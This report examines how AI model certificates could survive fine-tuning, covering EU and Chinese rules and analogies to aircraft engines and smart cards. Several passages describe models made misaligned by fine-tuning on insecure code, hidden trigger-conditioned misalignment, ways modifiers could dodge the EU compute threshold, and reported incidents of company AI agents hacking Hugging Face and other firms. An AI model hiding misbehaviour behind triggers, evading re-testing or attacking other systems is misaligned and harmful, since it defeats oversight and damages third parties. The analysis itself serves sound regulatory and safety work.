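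The modified model performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability level, though it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

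On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts. A test like OpenAI's therefore supports a broader capability claim than a test of the released file does:

Cap_B(W) is the maximum of score(W′, C) over every configuration C and every W′ that somebody can make from W with a training budget of B.

If this maximum is below the danger threshold and the shop spent less than B, the capability claim also holds for the shop's fine-tuned version. A capability certificate can therefore remain valid after the hash changes. The fine-tuned version needs a new tendency certificate, because testers measured the tendency of one set of weights in one configuration.

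OpenAI's best score came from a search, so it is only a lower bound on the maximum. The company was also testing its own product, used a near-final version of the weights, and did not give rival open models the same treatment, so it underestimated what those could do. Training methods have improved since August 2025, which is another reason the certificate would need an end date.

### Safety training that survived

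Further training does not always undo safe behaviour. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied four open models of 7 to 14 billion weights on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another model simulates the agent's tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that carry a risk. In one, the user asks the agent to increase the dose of a patient's medicine but doesn't state the new dose. Qwen 2.5 at first guessed a dose and entered it in the record, but after safety training it asked the user.

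All four models scored poorly on safety at first, although their developers had already given them safety training. Plaut therefore trained them to act safely, then trained them again to be helpful, and measured how much of the safety gain was left:

P = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

For instance, if a model scores 1.4 out of 3 after helpfulness training alone, 2.6 after safety training alone and 2.4 after both, then P = 1.0 / 1.2, or 83%. Plaut's average was 84%, with a range of 64% to 105% across models and settings.

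The result is compatible with the work on refusals, and Plaut does not claim otherwise. Most of that work measured whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, while Plaut mostly measured whether an agent checks before it acts. Asking for the missing dose is also fairly helpful, which may be why the two kinds of training conflicted less. The evidence is limited to small models, one training method and one benchmark, and Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was weak.

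Fine-tuning could void a certificate even if 84% of the improvement from safety training survives. Suppose safety training cuts a refund agent's rate of wrong payments from 5% to 0.5%, and a shop then fine-tunes the agent. If 84% of the improvement survives, the new rate is 0.5 + 0.16 × 4.5, or about 1.2%, which is above a 1% limit.

### The European Commission's one-third rule

Outside companies that modify a model face a different test from its developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a model provider's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training computing, the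 threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the line is about 3.3 × 10^24. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, about two to run the model and four to work out the corrections:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

At 1,000 tokens each, the shop's 3,000 conversations come to three million tokens. Training a model with a trillion weights on them would take 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^6, or about 2 × 10^19, operations. That is less than 1/150,000 of the line, which the shop would need over 500 billion tokens to reach.

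The training that made DeepSeek-V3.1 misaligned also used very little compute. If its 5,400 examples averaged 500 tokens, the training took at most about 10^19 operations. That is about 300,000 times below the threshold for a model with systemic risk and 3,000 times below the fallback threshold for other models.

The Commission does not expect the rule to apply to many modifications yet. Its guidelines call the criterion primarily forward-looking, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The rule determines who has to do the paperwork, so a modified model that falls below the threshold may still be unsafe. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, adds that possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation after a smaller change.

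A company could deliberately stay under the one-third threshold in several ways. If it trains its model on a parent model's outputs (distillation), the parent's computing does not count, although a strong parent can pass on a lot of skill with little computing. Computing used to generate training data that anyone can download does not count either. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a modification reported at 30% of the original model's computing could really have used 39%. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using less than a third.

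### Compute, purpose and measured change as triggers

A state that certifies models could require a new test when a modification uses a lot of compute, when the purpose changes, or when the measured behaviour changes. Six cases show where these triggers differ.

| Change | New trained file or hash? | More than a third of the compute? | New purpose? | Measured change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
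| The shop converts the weights to another file format | Yes | No | No | No |
| The shop adds an adapter trained on old conversations | Yes, the adapter | No | No | Possibly, if the tests include refusals |
| An operator trains DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code | Yes | No | Not if the declared purpose is coding | Yes |
| An operator trains a model on recipes, a fifth of them poisonous fish dishes | Yes | No | No | Only on questions about fish or the sea |
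| Anthropic replaces one version of Claude Mythos Preview with another | Yes | The rule does not cover a developer's own changes | No | Yes |
| The shop uses its unchanged refund agent to assess loan applications | No | No | Yes | Not on the old tests |

The compute trigger misses every case. Its advantage is that a modifier can calculate the number before training starts, without running any tests. But Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the same amount of compute changes a model more with some training methods than with others, and that removing skills or knowledge is much easier than adding them. They recommend experiments on how well compute predicts changes in behaviour for each common method. Nobody can set a sensible compute threshold for safety until those experiments are done, though the evidence on refusals suggests that it would be very low.

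The purpose trigger is the only one that covers the loan applications. The EU's AI Act already uses it for high-risk AI systems, where a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model has no intended purpose, so this test suits a certificate for a deployed system much better than one for weights.

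A company that wants to avoid the test can easily misstate its purpose for fine-tuning, because the state relies on the company to report it. An honestly stated purpose can also mislead. Fine-tuning for maths lessons has a harmless purpose, but it weakened refusals in Llama 2 and Mistral. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing too often and unknowingly makes it deceive its users. The ministry's declared purpose would be true, but a foreign state relying on it would not know about the deception.

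Measuring the change in behaviour is the most direct method, but the result depends on what the tester measures. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to score a model's abilities in four broad areas before and after the change and add up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|,

where a is the old score and b the new one. If a model goes from 4, 3, 5 and 4 to 4, 3, 5 and 3, then d = 1. If it keeps all four scores but stops refusing harmful requests, d = 0. They suggest adding scores for how a model tends to behave, but leave that for later work. For a tendency or safeguard claim, those scores are the part that matters, as the experiments with 100 harmless examples showed.

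The choice of questions can also decide whether a model passes. With a limit of 10%, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o would have failed on the eight selected questions and passed on the 48 fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 fine-tuning datasets to 8 open-weight models and tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A modifier could propose the test on which its model looked best, so the issuer should choose the questions and keep some secret.

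Secret test questions would not have caught the misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time on the usual questions, but 31.2% of the time when an instruction asked for answers formatted like code.

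Even after further training on as many as 10,000 good examples, models trained on insecure code looked fine on standard tests but could still misbehave when the prompt related to code. A company that notices misbehaviour, trains the model to correct it and passes the re-test may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe the problem is fixed. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but it would take little effort to guard against this problem. The issuer should see a sample of the new training data and write some of its test questions to resemble it.

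Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose the state allows the measured rate to rise by one percentage point before it orders a full test, and a company makes ten updates that each add 0.8 points. If the tester compares each version with the one before, no update triggers a full test, and the rate ends up 8 points higher. The tester should always compare a new version with the one the state certified.

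The three triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. Any new trained file would first get a short test, run on both the old and new versions, of refusals and of the event that the certificate limits. The formula given earlier for showing that two systems match puts this test at about 4,300 requests if 5% of outcomes switch between the versions and the margin is one percentage point. For a change of file format, showing that both versions produce the same outputs on a sample would be enough.

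A fine-tuned model would then need a full test if it failed the short test, had a new purpose or took heavy compute to train. It would need the short test even if the modifier used little compute or had a harmless purpose. The capability part of the certificate could stay in force throughout, as long as the original tests had allowed for fine-tuning on a larger budget than the modifier used. The shop can keep running the certified file until the results arrive.

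## Dividing duties between model makers and system builders: EU and Chinese rules

The European Union and China have already split the duty to run such tests between the companies that make models and the companies that build products on them.

### Two sets of duties in the EU

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. (Recitals guide the interpretation of a law, while its articles impose the duties.) The Act therefore has one set of rules for W and another for S = (W, C). The model rules still apply after a company builds the model into a product, so a developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model has both sets of duties.

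Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the model rules cover any company, including a foreign one, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Each must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.

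The system rules are strictest for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, or are AI components that keep such products safe. Others are high-risk because the law lists their use, for example in hiring or credit scoring. The system's provider, usually the company that sells it under its own name, must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. The system also needs a conformity assessment before sale. Some providers may do this themselves, and others need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved.

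In July 2026 the EU postponed these high-risk rules, days before many of them were due to start.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model makers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, 12 months late |

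The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. A system that reaches the market before the new rules apply to it can stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether new weights under an unchanged interface count as a significant design change. A seller could reasonably argue that they do not, even though the fine-tuning experiments show how much behaviour can change.

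### What a model maker must tell a system builder

Article 53 of the AI Act requires model makers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the tasks the model suits, its acceptable uses, its architecture, its input formats and the means of integrating it, but not evaluation results. For models with systemic risk, makers must include evaluation results in their documentation for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The regulator may therefore hold detailed test results that the company building the product has never seen.

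A builder of a high-risk system has a stronger claim, because Article 25(4) requires it to have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. The July 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from the duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. This is awkward when a company downloads weights from a public website, because it may have no contact with the developer beyond accepting a licence.

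Under the Act, a company that turns an existing AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

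Builders who think a model maker has broken the rules can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A complaint may help a builder's next product more than one already on sale.

### How far the Code of Practice reaches into the system

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which model makers can follow to show that they comply. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to makers of models with systemic risk, which its drafters assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies.

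Although the chapter excludes AI systems from its scope, it requires signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the software that others may build around the model, and the computing power available when it runs. An appendix on evaluations requires tests to match the scaffolds and tools of the expected use, based on the integrations that the company plans or considers. Known integrations of similar models also count if the company cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. Where misuse is the concern, testers must also match the skill and effort of realistic attackers.

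This does oblige signatories to test composed systems. A signatory that knew of the research agents in Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests, for example, could hardly rely on GPT-5.5's bare-model result. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that people get around. But the margin need only be "appropriate", so two companies could choose very different ones.

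The duty covers only integrations that a model maker can foresee, and no developer can foresee the system prompt of every shop. It also covers only systemic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code therefore gives a signatory good reason to test whether its model can plan a cyberattack with tools, but no reason to test whether the same model recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

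Signatories report their findings to the AI Office before they put the model on the market. The report has to list the versions on sale, explain why the risks are acceptable and include the maker's own system prompt. It can therefore describe the maker's chatbot quite closely and still leave out other companies' products. After release, signatories have to monitor the model inside the systems they run themselves, but for other people's systems they rely on sources such as user feedback and incident reports.

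### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office says it will normally start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

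These are powers to investigate and punish. The AI Office does not approve each model before release, so a model on sale in Europe has not necessarily passed any government test.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month, which would be the first serious use of the powers. The cause was a series of incidents in which the companies' agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and three other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption in the Act protects the companies, though this is disputed. Recital 97 does exclude models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. If the lawyers are right, a set of weights connected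 to tools can damage other companies' computers before the model rules apply to it.

The AI Office also supervises some systems, mainly those whose maker also made the model. National authorities supervise most of the rest. They also supervise systems related to regulated products, even when one company makes both the model and the system. If OpenAI built a medical device on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the device.

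### China: filing a service and registering an application

China's rules focus on the service offered to the public and treat the model as part of it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, cover generative AI services offered to the public. Those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a safety assessment and a filing. In practice, the company submits its documents to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the CAC publishes a list of the services that complete the process.

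If an application directly calls a filed model, its operator can usually register the application with the local CAC office, naming the filed model, instead of filing. The operator does not normally have to repeat the full assessment of the model, though local offices can ask for their own paperwork. A company that fine-tunes the filed model would generally have to file. This is stricter than the EU's one-third compute rule, which exempts nearly all fine-tuning companies from a model provider's duties.

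The main test document is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a recommended national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its introduction describes it as support for filing and registration. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, is unsure how strictly its tougher parts can be enforced.

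The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical information. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software checks a sample of the same size. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.

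Two more tests, each with at least 300 questions, measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Without the second limit, a model that refused everything would pass.

The 90% threshold is a rough test. A service with a true rate of 89% would still pass about one time in six by luck. Because the questions target known risks, a service that failed 10% of them would fail far less often with ordinary users, so the score is a poor estimate of behaviour in use. The minimum number of questions on each risk is also small. Only two of the 31 risks concern the accuracy and usefulness of sensitive services, and the minimum for each is 20 questions. If a company included only the required 40 in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. The service could get all 20 wrong and lose only two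 percentage points.

The standard also tests less of the system than its title suggests. It defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so the 90% score leaves out the filters that a real service would add afterwards. The test method doesn't specify the system prompt, documents or tools. The test is therefore close to a bare-model test, r(W, C₀), although the regime regulates services. The European Code, by contrast, applies only to models but requires their developers to test them inside systems.

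Other parts of the standard cover the configuration. Operators must screen users' inputs, employ enough monitoring staff and tell users which models the service relies on. They must also reassess safety in-house after "important" model updates, a term the standard does not define. A change to the system prompt may not count as a model update, so an incident like Grok's in July 2025 might not trigger a new assessment under this clause.

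The 2025 standard has no clause on the re-use of filed models, which leaves the matter to the CAC's filing and registration practice. The February 2024 technical document that its drafters built on required providers to use only filed models when they relied on someone else's.

### A foreign model inside a medical advice app

Suppose a company in Berlin builds an app that asks patients about their symptoms, looks up passages in a medical handbook and advises them whether to see a doctor. An American developer owns and hosts the model and has signed the Code.

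The developer tests the model, equipped with the tools it expects people to use, for weapons, hacking and the other systemic risks, and reports to the AI Office. The Berlin company tests the app. Under current medical device law, software that guides decisions on diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device that a notified body must assess. From August 2028, that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The Commission may reduce some of these requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and has until August 2027 to specify where. The Act lets the notified body request access to the trained model if it cannot settle its doubts any other way, but the weights are on the American developer's computers.

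Neither set of tests would catch a model update that makes the app's advice more dangerous. Suppose the notified body approves the app when it gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of consultations. Six months later, the developer updates the model under the same name, and the rate rises to 2%. At 10,000 consultations a day, that is an increase from 50 dangerous answers to 200. The developer's tests for systemic risk would not detect this, and the notified body's evidence describes the older version. The Berlin company might notice through its own monitoring. Otherwise, patients depend on whether the written agreement obliges the developer to announce updates and keep the old version available long enough for a new test.

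In China, the same company would probably fail at the start if the American model is not on the CAC's list. It could not register the app as one that calls a filed model. It could try to file the service itself, but the standard calls for evidence about the training data, which the American developer holds. That evidence includes a manual check of at least 4,000 items in which at least 96% are acceptable. Published weights would not solve the problem, because developers rarely publish all the training data.

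The practical solution is to replace the American model with a filed Chinese one, which makes the app a different system with the same name and interface. The operator must take protective measures suited to medical information, but the standard sets no minimum score for medical accuracy. China's medical device regulator has separate rules that may apply if the software performs a diagnosis. The handbook is another weak point. An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most of the models they tested less safe, and the filing test can be run without the app's documents.

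| Question about the app | EU, with the American model | China, with a filed Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests for help with weapons or hacking? | The developer, with expected tools and scaffolds | The standard has no test of such capabilities |
| Who tests the model's text for banned content? | No fixed test | The company that filed the model, on at least 1,000 questions |
| Who tests the medical advice? | The app company and a notified body, if the app is a medical device | The app company chooses its measures; device rules may add a test |
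| Who retests after a model update? | Depends largely on the written agreement and on whether the change is significant | The company that filed the model, if the update is "important" |
| What can nobody easily check? | Whether the developer's results hold inside the app | Whether the filing result holds inside the app |

### What another government could rely on

A government outside the EU that wanted to admit the Berlin app could reasonably use the notified body's certificate as evidence about the deployed system, if it also asked which version of the model the assessors had tested. The certificate covers a named product and a stated purpose. The government would get very little evidence about the American model alone, because the AI Office treats the developer's report as confidential and issues no certificate. It could see that the developer had signed the Code, but according to the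 July 2026 regulation, such codes do not create a legal presumption of compliance.

From China, a foreign government would get an entry on a public list, which is evidence that the company completed a process covering training data, refusals and content. The entry does not include a hash, the test questions or the score. Many of the tests also enforce Chinese political rules, which the foreign government may not share. A government would learn almost nothing about hacking risks from the entry, and a little about hate speech.

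Both regimes control access to a home market. Neither produces an interstate certificate, because neither was designed to give another state a result it could use in place of its own tests. They also don't accept another state's results in place of their own requirements. An American institute's evaluation could help a developer prepare its report for the AI Office, but the developer would still have to file the report, and the Office could still ask for access to the model and run its own tests.

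## Recognising foreign certificates for parts and wholes: aircraft engines and IT security

States rarely accept each other's test results for AI, but for decades they have accepted them for aircraft and for security products such as smart cards. Regulators in both fields certify important parts separately from the product built around them, so they have had to work out what the people certifying the whole product can conclude from a part's certificate.

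### An engine's certificate and the aircraft's

A type certificate approves a design and covers every engine built to it. An American engine maker first shows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets the engine rules. That approval alone does not allow an airline to fly with the engine. According to the FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines*, the engine must also meet the installation rules for the kind of aircraft it will power. The FAA office that certifies the aircraft approves the installation.

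A manual links the two stages. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. Subpart A*, the engine maker must write it before receiving the certificate and include the attachment points, the greatest load they can bear and the connections for pipes and wires. A fuller text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Part 33*, adds the instruments that the aircraft needs to control the engine, with their accuracy and speed of response. If the engine relies on components outside its own design, the manual must also state how reliable they have to be. For example, if an engine's control unit uses an airspeed signal from the aircraft, the engine's certificate holds only if the aircraft maker supplies a signal as reliable as the manual requires.

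The maker chooses the engine's power and thrust ratings, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) each rating must be the lowest value that all engines of the type can be expected to produce. If engines of one design deliver between 119 and 123 kilonewtons, the maker cannot claim more than 119. An aircraft designer can then calculate the take-off distance for the weakest engine. Operating limits must also allow for instrument error, so a temperature limit must leave a margin if the gauge may be 10 degrees out.

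After certification, owners follow the maker's instructions for continued airworthiness, which cover maintenance. Changes to the engine need approval, and the FAA's engine certification guidance, *AC 33-2B* (1993), treats changes that affect the installation as a separate topic. A company other than the original manufacturer needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change to an aircraft, such as fitting a different engine.

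The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the second stage matters. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered the software on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The engines had not failed, and testing them on their own would not have revealed the problem.

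### What other states accept in aviation

An airworthiness certificate covers one complete aircraft. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind modern civil aviation, requires its members to recognise a certificate from an aircraft's state of registration if it was issued under rules that meet the international minimum standards. An aircraft registered in Kenya can therefore land in Japan without a Japanese review of its design.

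A state that wants to register a foreign design usually issues its own approval, but bilateral agreements reduce the work. Under the agreement between the US and the EU, in force since 2011, the importing regulator validates the exporting regulator's type certificate. It accepts much of the original work and concentrates on new technology and on points where the two sets of rules differ. Shared rules also help. For example, ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, uses the same wording as the US in its requirements for engine manuals.

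States can also reconsider after recognising a foreign certificate. After the second 737 MAX crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the US did, and the EU's regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again in January 2021.

Regulators can find it easier to accept a part than the whole product. China certified the C919, its first large modern airliner, in 2022. American and European regulators had certified its engines, made by an American-French company, in 2016, but the European regulator was still examining the aircraft itself in 2025.

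### Certified products and their assumptions

Aviation rules mostly guard against failures and mistakes, but security products, like AI systems, also face attackers. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard for evaluating these products. The developer writes a security target, which describes the product, its claimed protections and the environment in which it should work. An independent laboratory checks the claims, and a national body issues the certificate. The depth of the check ranges from evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7. The process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs*, a large automated analysis of these certificates (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

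The certificate applies to a "target of evaluation", which can be smaller than the product customers buy. A report by Centro Criptológico Nacional, the Spanish certification body, covers a series of Huawei network devices but excludes the operating system inside them. Assumptions about the product's surroundings can narrow a certificate further. Janovsky and colleagues cite a study of a Windows version that held an EAL4 certificate in 2004. The evaluation had assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, so it was of little help to anyone who connected the computer to the internet.

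Readers need the security target to find such limits. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says in *Certified products* that a certificate must always come with the security target and a certification report. Its *Common Criteria* page adds that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

The evidence that certification improves security is mixed. Janovsky and colleagues linked 3,114 publicly known vulnerabilities to 362 certified products, and found that the products had much the same kinds of weakness as open-source software. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws (the rank correlation was −0.28), but not clearly fewer. The program that made the links was right about 90% of the time, and the correlation does not show that the extra testing made the flaws less severe.

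### How the evidence about a chip reaches the card

A smart card consists of a chip and the software that runs on it, usually from different companies. Composite evaluation lets card makers reuse the chip's evaluation instead of paying for it again. One laboratory tests the chip, and a second tests the finished card using the first laboratory's evidence. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) specifies who may see which information.

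| Evidence about the chip | Software developer | Company that assembles the card | Laboratory that tests the card | Body that certifies the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security target | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| User guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certification report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special report for composite evaluation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specially prepared test chips, if the laboratory asks for them | No | No | Yes | No |

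The special report carries the sensitive material. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's template, *ETR for composite evaluation*, the report includes the attacks the first laboratory considered, its observations and its recommendations. The second laboratory uses the report to check that the card's software uses the chip properly, then tests and attacks the assembled card. Under an earlier template, SOGIS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), the second laboratory is to inform the chip's certification body if it finds a flaw in the chip.

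A special report can be used for this purpose for 18 months. If several products build on one another, the limit applies to the oldest report in the chain. The body that certifies the card can demand a new assessment of the chip sooner if attack methods have changed significantly.

States could use the same arrangement for weights. The laboratory that tested the weights would send a confidential report to the laboratory testing the shop's refund agent, listing the prompts and scaffolds that came closest to causing harm. The shop would never see the list. However, the smart card rules forbid the special report from including information that affects national security. If a model can break into company networks, the first laboratory might be unable to send the findings the second needs most. The report would also need to expire sooner than 18 months, since attack methods for AI change faster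 than those for smart cards.

Common Criteria has a second method for combining separately evaluated products, called composed evaluation. It can support claims of resistance to attackers only up to the "enhanced-basic" level, whereas composite evaluation can support claims up to "high". The Joint Interpretation Library describes the composed method as unsuitable for smart cards. A state that let operators combine any approved weights with any approved scaffold, without testing the combination, would have even weaker assurance than composed evaluation provides.

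### Changing a certified product

A certified product that changes can follow one of two routes, described in the CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021). (The CCDB is the group of national bodies that develops Common Criteria. A newer version of the rules dates from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the Swedish certification body's procedure.)

The developer usually starts by writing an analysis of the change for the body that issued the certificate. If that body agrees the change is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate. If the change is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any old results that still apply. Changing the product's name is normally minor, claiming a new security function is major, and fixing a bug can be either. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one, so developers compare each new version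 with the certified one to prevent gradual drift.

A third procedure, re-assessment, applies to an unchanged product that faces new attacks. If the product has become less resistant to attack and the owner publishes the result, the certificate stays in force with the lower level on record. If the owner keeps that result private, the certificate is archived. An AI certificate could use the same rule when a better scaffold raises the measured capability of unchanged weights.

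A chatbot's certificate has to include the model weights in the target of evaluation. In IT security, replacing hardware or software outside the target is likely to count as a minor change if the interface stays the same. If the weights were outside the target, a developer could replace them beneath the same interface and call the change minor.

The process also depends on honest and open analysis. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to products in which vulnerabilities had appeared. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Several dismissed flaws as outside the target of evaluation, and the reasoning was in documents that outsiders could not read.

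### Which certificates cross borders

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had 36 participating countries when Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some issue certificates, and the others only accept them. The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it judged that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to cyber security and saw little domestic demand for certificates, but it still recognises foreign ones. Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years unless the issuer extends them.

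The global arrangement recognises evaluations only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 when the product follows a profile that participants developed together. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* describes a separate European agreement, SOG-IS, which covers smart cards up to the highest levels. States accept one another's results for the hardest attacks only within this small group, whose members trust one another's laboratories. A government outside Europe therefore has no duty to accept the more demanding findings in a European smart card certificate.

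China and Russia are outside the global arrangement. Different standards alone do not explain their absence. *Update on the IT security standards in China*, by the security testing company atsec, describes China's national standard GB/T 18336 as identical to Common Criteria. China brought a new edition into force in November 2024, according to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 18336.3-2024* (2024). Two states can use the same method and still not accept each other's certificates, because recognition also requires trust in the laboratories and the bodies that supervise them. If Washington and Beijing agreed on how to test AI models, they would still have to decide whether to trust each other's laboratories and supervisory bodies.

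### ROCA: one flaw in many certified products

In 2017, researchers found a serious flaw in products that had passed these checks. Many smart cards protect their owners' signatures with RSA, a form of cryptography based on two large secret prime numbers, p and q. The card publishes their product, N = p × q. The system is secure because nobody can work out p and q from N in a reasonable time.

Generating large primes is slow on a small chip. The German manufacturer Infineon supplied a software library that took a shortcut, according to Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. All its primes had the form

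p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of the first few dozen or more primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. The only secrets were the numbers k and a.

Suppose M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An ordinary prime larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210. A prime from the library could leave only 12, because the powers of 65537 repeat after 12 steps. The library used a much larger M, for which the allowed remainders were a tiny fraction of those possible. For the shortest keys, each prime had 256 binary digits but only about 99 bits of randomness.

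The same pattern appears in N, which is public. Anyone could therefore recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds, and an attacker could use the pattern to recover p and q. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common length, would take at most 141 years on one processor core, or about $40,000 of computing rented across many machines. On average it would cost half that. Svenda's *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (2025) gives about 6 × 10¹⁵ years of processor time for a properly random key of that length.

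Some of the affected devices had certificates at EAL5+, well up the scale. The laboratories had received the library only as compiled code. The researchers could not read the code on the chip at all, but they found the flaw by generating large numbers of keys and looking for statistical oddities. Svenda reports that the team has collected more than 60 million key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 kinds of card. The case is encouraging for people who test AI systems from the outside, because sampling outputs uncovered a flaw that a formal evaluation had missed.

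The flaw spread because so many products contained the library. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimates that it affected at least a billion chips. These included chips in identity documents in Slovakia, Austria, Spain, Taiwan, Brazil and several other countries, and security chips in Lenovo, HP and other computers. In Estonia, the flaw affected 800,000 identity cards, which Estonians use to sign documents, vote online and access nearly 5,000 services.

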